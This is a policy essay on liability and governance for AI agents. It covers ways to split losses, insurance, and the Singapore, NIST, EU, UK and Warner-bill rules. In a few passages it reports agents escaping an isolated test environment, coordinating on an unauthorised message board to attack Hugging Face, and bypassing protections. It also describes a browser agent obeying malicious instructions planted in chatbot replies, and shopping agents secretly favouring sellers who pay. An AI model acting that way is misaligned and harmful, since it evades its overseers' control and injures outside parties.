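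Srinivasan makes a strong case that the missing records are the central problem. This also narrows the disagreement with Herbosch, whose Lawfare article considers the developer and user of one system and doesn't discuss agents that choose one another. With a reliable record of each handoff, a court could apply ordinary joint liability to the fire much as it does to a building accident with several contractors. The neighbour could not otherwise find out whose agent left out the power rating, even with a loss-of-chance calculation or a stricter rule on training data. Existing law therefore seems workable in a marketplace that requires shared records, but much weaker for agents that meet on the open internet.

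Kolt (2026) argues that agency law's usual remedies for unreliable agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law also lacks adequate tools for dealing with hidden principals, but that lawmakers should adapt it instead of abandoning it. One example might be a shopping agent that appears to act only for its user but favours sellers who pay its developer.

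### The developer's share

Model developers are often the hardest parties to hold liable. They supply the same model to thousands of deployers, their contracts with those deployers may limit what they owe, and they can usually blame the deployer's choice of tools and permissions. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, concludes that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers. In the server purchase, there is good reason for the developer to pay nothing, because the harness checked the limit incorrectly. The gaps matter more when a model does something harmful that no deployer asked for or could have prevented.

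The US government has chosen to rely on lawsuits, although it is unclear who would be held liable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making AI's creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which legal experts doubted that current law makes creators liable. For instance, the main US hacking law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting by itself. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human without anyone being liable. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil calls for three changes to make AI companies liable for what their systems do.

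After Anthropic disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". This is a threat of government action, but it gives an injured person no new claim.

Two proposals in Congress would go further. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. It wouldn't affect an ordinary purchase by an agent. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It could make claims against developers much easier, but it would also remove the incentive that a negligence rule gives them to prove they were careful. Developers would still have a financial reason to prevent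 harm, since they would pay for it whether or not they had been careful.

### One loss under three rules

Srinivasan lists three ways to divide a loss among developers whose agents combined without a person's direct approval. The $100,000 fire can illustrate them if we leave out the buyer and the installer and assume that X was 50% at fault, Y 30% and Z 20%.

Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect the whole $100,000 from any company that is liable, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. Under proportional liability, each company owes only its own share. The third option is a presumption that X, whose agent started the chain, bears primary responsibility. Srinivasan doesn't specify how X could rebut it, so assume that X owes everything except the shares it can prove belong to others. The neighbour would then recover:

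| Situation | Joint and several | Proportional | Presumption against X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full records, all three can pay | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Full records, Y is bankrupt | $100,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| No records that show any company's fault | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

When the records are complete and everyone can pay, the choice of rule hardly matters. Joint and several liability protects the neighbour if Y goes bankrupt, but someone must still show that at least one company was at fault, so it doesn't help when evidence is missing. The presumption helps with missing evidence but not with Y's bankruptcy. A legislature worried about both problems could combine the two rules by presuming X liable for the full amount and letting X recover what it can from Y and Z.

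Joint and several liability can be harsh on a minor contributor. If Y is bankrupt and the court divides its $30,000 between the others in proportion to their fault, X pays about $71,400 and Z about $28,600. If X is bankrupt too, Z pays the full $100,000 despite having only a fifth of the fault. Small developers might then refuse to let unknown agents use their services, or only large companies might be able to afford the risk. Proportional liability avoids this but leaves the shortfall with the neighbour, who had no part in choosing any of the agents.

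The presumption gives X a strong reason to keep good logs, which could halve its bill, and encourages it to restrict which agents its own can call. Y and Z have less reason to be careful if they expect X to pay, unless X can make them accept responsibility by contract before its agent deals with theirs. The European policy institute interface points to a precedent in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from a car's occupant to its manufacturer or software developer once the car is sufficiently autonomous. The parallel is only partial, because a car company can test the whole driving system before selling it, while X's developer may never have heard of Z.

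It is also debatable whether the presumption should fall on X. The buyer decided to let the agent contact outside companies and may have been able to switch that off. When a consumer uses a ready-made assistant, a presumption against the developer makes more sense. When a company configures its own agent, a presumption against the deployer would put the cost on the party that set the permissions.

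Existing law contains parts of these rules. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as property damage, but divides liability for losses such as pain and suffering according to fault. The EU's Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers jointly and severally liable and adds presumptions for cases that are too hard to prove. In Europe, the neighbour might therefore recover the full amount even if Y were bankrupt and some records were missing. A business with the same damage to its office would have no claim under the Directive and would depend on national negligence law.

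### What insurance covers

General liability insurance, which many businesses hold, pays mainly for injury to other people and damage to their property. It would normally cover a claim for the fire but not the buyer's overspend, because that bad bargain harms no one else. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude harm arising from generative AI by adding standard wording from Verisk, which drafts many of the industry's policy forms. A narrower version excludes only claims such as defamation. A deployer's current policy may therefore not cover the fire, even if an older one would have.

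Some exclusions go further. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted one for directors' and professional liability policies that excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. A consultant who used an agent to choose a client's servers could then lose cover for the advice.

Specialist policies have started to fill the gap. In 2025, Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, links insurance for agents to an audit against its own standard. Coverage depends on what triggers a payment. A policy that pays only when an agent's performance declines might not cover the server purchase, because the procurement agent's fault, reading its limit only once, was present from the start.

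Insurers have few past losses caused by agents on which to base prices, and losses may not be independent. One faulty model update could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day, whereas fires in different cities rarely happen together. Deployers that record their agents' mistakes and near misses would give insurers better data for setting prices, and might get cheaper cover in return.

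## What governments and standards bodies ask of deployers

Liability rules mostly matter after a loss. Governments have also begun to set out what a deployer should do beforehand, but most of their instruments are voluntary, cover only certain uses or are still proposals. None would have legally required the buyer in the server purchase to check its agent's spending limit again before the agent accepted the $14,000 offer.

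### Singapore's framework

The most detailed guidance comes from Singapore, which launched it on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's telecoms and media regulator, wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reached version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

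IMDA recommends that deployers assess, before deployment, how likely a mistake is and how much harm it could do. One factor is how easily a change can be reversed, and IMDA notes that this may be hard if the change leads to a contract or a sale. The deployer should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs. The agent's authority should expire after a set time or session, and shouldn't exceed that of the person who granted it.

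Each agent should also have its own identity, linked to a department, a user or a supervising agent. If an agent is linked to a supervising agent, the deployer still has to link the supervising agent to a person. An expiry rule wouldn't necessarily have prevented the overspend, because the old limit could have stayed in force until the session ended.

IMDA asks deployers to have a person approve high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions while the agent is running. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanent deletions, payments and sending communications. Under this rule, a manager would probably have had to approve the $14,000 payment, and might have stopped it if the request had shown the current limit. Taken literally, though, the rule would also cover every message to a supplier, as Waghmare and Sufi's top class does.

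IMDA also suggests tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject or change an action, since a low rejection rate may mean they approve everything. But a low rate doesn't prove carelessness, so a deployer would learn more by occasionally inserting a dangerous test request, as the research vendor did in Anthropic's experiment.

After deployment, the organisation should keep logs that nobody can delete, audit them regularly and review changes to the system according to their risk. For example, a new model may need a full governance review, while a small change to a prompt may not.

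One of the framework's company case studies is from Dayos, which makes business software. Dayos scored each type of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review the request. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, proposes a fix for an engineer to approve in another 30%, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%. Scoring severity separately from reversibility is sensible, but Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible, even though someone whose access is withdrawn still knows what they have read.

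In another case study, the data company Terminal 3 describes a payroll agent that works under a separate signed credential each month. The credential caps the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside its terms. This control is much stronger than an instruction in a prompt, but like any signed mandate, it can enforce an outdated limit. These case studies come from the companies themselves, so they illustrate the advice but do not show that it reduces losses.

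IMDA recommends testing agents both individually and together. It acknowledges that outcomes are harder to predict when an agent deals with outside systems that its deployer can't inspect, but it doesn't ask the organisations that run those systems to join the tests. The closest example of joint testing is a trial in which Google and three Singapore agencies ran a browser-operating agent against real chatbots, some of them in a test environment. When a chatbot's reply contained malicious instructions, the agent sometimes opened whatever web address it was given.

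The drug company MSD avoids much of this by restricting vendors' agents to the vendors' own products by default. A procurement agent can't work that way, because its job is to deal with outsiders.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

The US government's main effort is NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which supports industry-led standards and open protocols. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with AI companies, launched it in February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative aims for agents that people can adopt with confidence, that act securely for their users and that work with one another.

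The initiative isn't binding, and it has no rules yet for what a deployer must do before, during or after an agent acts. Its early outputs were mainly consultations, including a request for information on agent security. NIST's related project on agent identity was still at the planning stage in November. Government contracts or customers can later make NIST guidance mandatory, so companies have reason to respond to the consultations.

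### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its detailed duties on logging and human oversight cover only high-risk systems, which include many used to recruit staff, judge people's creditworthiness or decide who gets public benefits. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that buys servers would not.

The Act calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market the provider. A high-risk system's provider must build in automatic logging and make it possible for a person to understand, override and stop the system. The deployer then has its own duties:

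- Before use, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. An employer must also tell affected workers.
- During use, it must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system.
- Afterwards, it must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed poses a serious risk.

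The oversight duty requires that someone be able to intervene, but it doesn't require a person to approve each irreversible action. Intervention is easier to arrange than approval, but it may be of little use when an agent can commit to a deal within seconds.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Most free and open-source components are exempt. These agreements could help investigators trace a failure across companies, but the requirement works poorly for agents chosen in the middle of a task.

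The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards companies need for compliance weren't ready. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. That duty protects people, so it doesn't help a seller's agent find out whether the buyer is also using an agent.

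### The UK Information Commissioner's Office

Data protection law already applies to any agent that handles personal information, whatever the agent's level of risk. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must assess high-risk uses in advance, limit the data to what is necessary and keep it secure. It must also report any breach that puts people at risk. These duties apply whether an employee or an agent makes a mistake.

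*ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO made enquiries about agents to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections or reached other organisations' systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The enquiries don't mean the ICO has found a breach of the law.

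One of the outside systems belonged to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. A follow-up investigation by the research group METR, cited by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate it. OpenAI ran all of these agents, so it was fairly clear who should answer for them, although the attack harmed another company.

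The ICO also ran a call for evidence from 8 October to 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts 30 requests across six themes. Eight concern transparency, such as how an agent can summarise what it did and whose data it used. Others cover tamper-evident logs that identify the agent, and what developers should tell deployers so that each knows its legal role. For example, if a price-comparison agent receives a customer's details from another company's agent, its operator may be a second controller or may be processing the data for that company, which affects whom the customer can hold to account.

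The call for evidence creates no new duties. It will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). In *Next steps*, the ICO also promises consultations on updated guidance about automated decisions. Even a strict code would barely affect the server purchase, which may involve no personal information beyond a few names and email addresses.

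### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, the same day that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill is not law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Warner cited the attack when presenting the bill, but the bill is mainly about consumers' access to online platforms. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, explains that the earlier discussion draft would let people designate "custodial user agents" to deal with large platforms for them, for example by shopping or changing account settings. Agents that an AI company is testing internally would presumably fall outside that definition.

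According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the draft would impose a duty of loyalty to the user and strictly limit making money from the user's data. It would also let users switch agents without losing access to a platform. The June announcement (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) added that an agent would have to make clear to websites that it has valid authorisation, and that NIST would identify technical standards for checking this.

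These duties would apply mainly before and during a transaction. The loyalty duty could address the hidden principals that worry Lee. It wouldn't help the buyer of the servers, because the bill as introduced covers consumer-facing agents (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

### The server purchase under each instrument

The table compares the instruments on five duties that could have prevented the overspend or made it easier to trace. NIST's initiative has no column because it imposes none of them. The entries for the AI AGENT Act are based on the summaries of the draft.

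| Duty | Singapore's framework | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | UK data protection law | AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Yes, though it may be a supervising agent | Yes, trained people who oversee the system | The organisation, as controller | The agent's provider has duties to the user |
| Limit on authority | Yes, minimum access that expires | Only the provider's instructions for use | Only on the use of personal data | The user's express authorisation |
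| Approval of irreversible actions | Yes | No, but a person must be able to intervene | No, but people can seek human review of significant automated decisions | Not in the summaries |
| Record shared across organisations | No, only the deployer's own logs | No, only each company's own logs | No | Not in the summaries |
| Joint testing | Only of the deployer's own agents | No | No | Not in the summaries |
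| Does it cover the server purchase? | Yes, if the buyer adopts it | No | Only any personal data | No |

Singapore's framework does best of the four, but it is the only one that isn't meant to be law. A buyer that followed it would have had a good chance of catching the overspend. If the buyer had missed the overspend, there would have been a good log on one side of the deal and possibly none on the other.

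### Duties that nobody has

No instrument in the table requires companies to keep a shared record of a transaction or to test their agents together. IMDA advises deployers to ask vendors for logs of tool calls, but the seller in a transaction is a counterparty, not a vendor, and may have good commercial reasons to refuse to share its logs.

Nobody is required to tell a seller when an agent's authority changes. IMDA recommends tracking every agent's permissions in one place. This would help the buyer, but the seller would still be relying on an old mandate. A duty to publish revocations would be more useful if sellers also had to check them.

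Under reporting rules, companies may have to report data breaches and serious incidents, but not an ordinary mistake that costs a counterparty money. For example, if a buyer's agent places a duplicate order, the buyer can wait for the seller to notice.

A marketplace operator could take on most of these duties, since it sets the terms and sees both sides of the deal, but none of the instruments assigns them to it. IMDA's list of responsible parties covers model developers through end users but does not list the operator of a market where agents meet separately. Warner's bill addresses large platforms, but mainly to require them to give agents access. The Australian report's open tier has no marketplace, so no operator could take on the duties there.

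### What developers disclose

IMDA tells deployers to seek information about an agent from its supplier, but little may be publicly available. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications, five operated a browser or a device, and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of them about safety, testing and social impact.

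They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56%. The business platforms, which a company might well use for procurement, did worst:

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business platforms | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications | 42 of 96 (44%) |

For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers published no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories. The paper names four agents whose safety documents cover the agent itself and not just its model, which matters because a test of the model alone does not assess the harness. One of the paper's case studies counts only two such agents.

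Information about control was somewhat easier to find. Developers documented how to pause or stop 20 agents, but not four others that run autonomously. The researchers found no evidence that 21 agents tell people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six agents presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that sites could verify their source.

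Staufer and colleagues used public information and didn't test the agents' behaviour, so developers may have safeguards that the study didn't record. They invited the companies to correct the entries, but only four gave substantive comments. A business customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement, and some developers have probably published more since. The sample leaves out specialised agents and those that companies build for their own use, so it doesn't describe the whole market.

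Some of the gaps exist because control is divided between companies. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets a business configure its own agents on top of OpenAI's models. The business can't inspect the model, and HubSpot can't foresee every way the agents will be used. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested the product's security, but it doesn't publish the method or results. A deployer in that position would have to run its own tests or rely on the supplier's claims.

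### New rules or existing law

The first argument for relying on existing law is its breadth. Rijo reports that four UK regulators, including the ICO and the competition authority, agreed in March 2026 that current rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection apply to agents. Courts can also apply contract and negligence law, and California needed only a short statute to stop defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

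Enforcement can also produce results without a new law. After two years of scrutiny, ten large AI developers changed how they handle personal data or promised to, according to Stan. This is encouraging, but the ICO is still checking whether the companies keep their promises, and it says current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with the law.

Detailed rules may also come too early. In January, the ICO described agents as at an early stage, with many uses unproven. IMDA could revise its voluntary framework within four months, whereas the EU had to pass an amendment to give companies 16 more months to prepare for the first high-risk duties. But leaving the law vague has a drawback. In its survey, the ICO asks whether uncertainty about data protection has delayed or stopped companies' deployment of agents.

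Supporters of new rules can point to gaps in existing law. Data protection law covers personal information and the AI Act's main duties cover high-risk uses, so an ordinary purchase between two companies' agents can fall outside both. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting appears insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. Their index is good evidence for the first conclusion but weaker evidence for the second, because it doesn't show that agents with more documentation cause fewer losses.

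Consumer agents also raise the question of whether platforms will give them access. Goodman (2026) argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* that independent agents could help people find better deals and avoid manipulative design, but that platforms could also use agents to control what people do. Existing law offers no simple way to settle such conflicts. Staufer and colleagues note that Amazon has threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent. Warner's bill would require agents to show their authorisation and large platforms to give them access.

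New law seems hardest to justify for duties within one company. A buyer already has a reason to check its spending limit, because it will probably bear the loss. The case for new law is stronger where a company can't protect itself alone, for example because only the developer has the test results or only a counterparty keeps the records.

Rules for marketplaces where AI agents trade should be narrow enough for companies to follow. If 20 companies each had one agent in a marketplace, testing every pair would take 190 joint tests. Requiring a shared transaction ID for each deal would take far less work.
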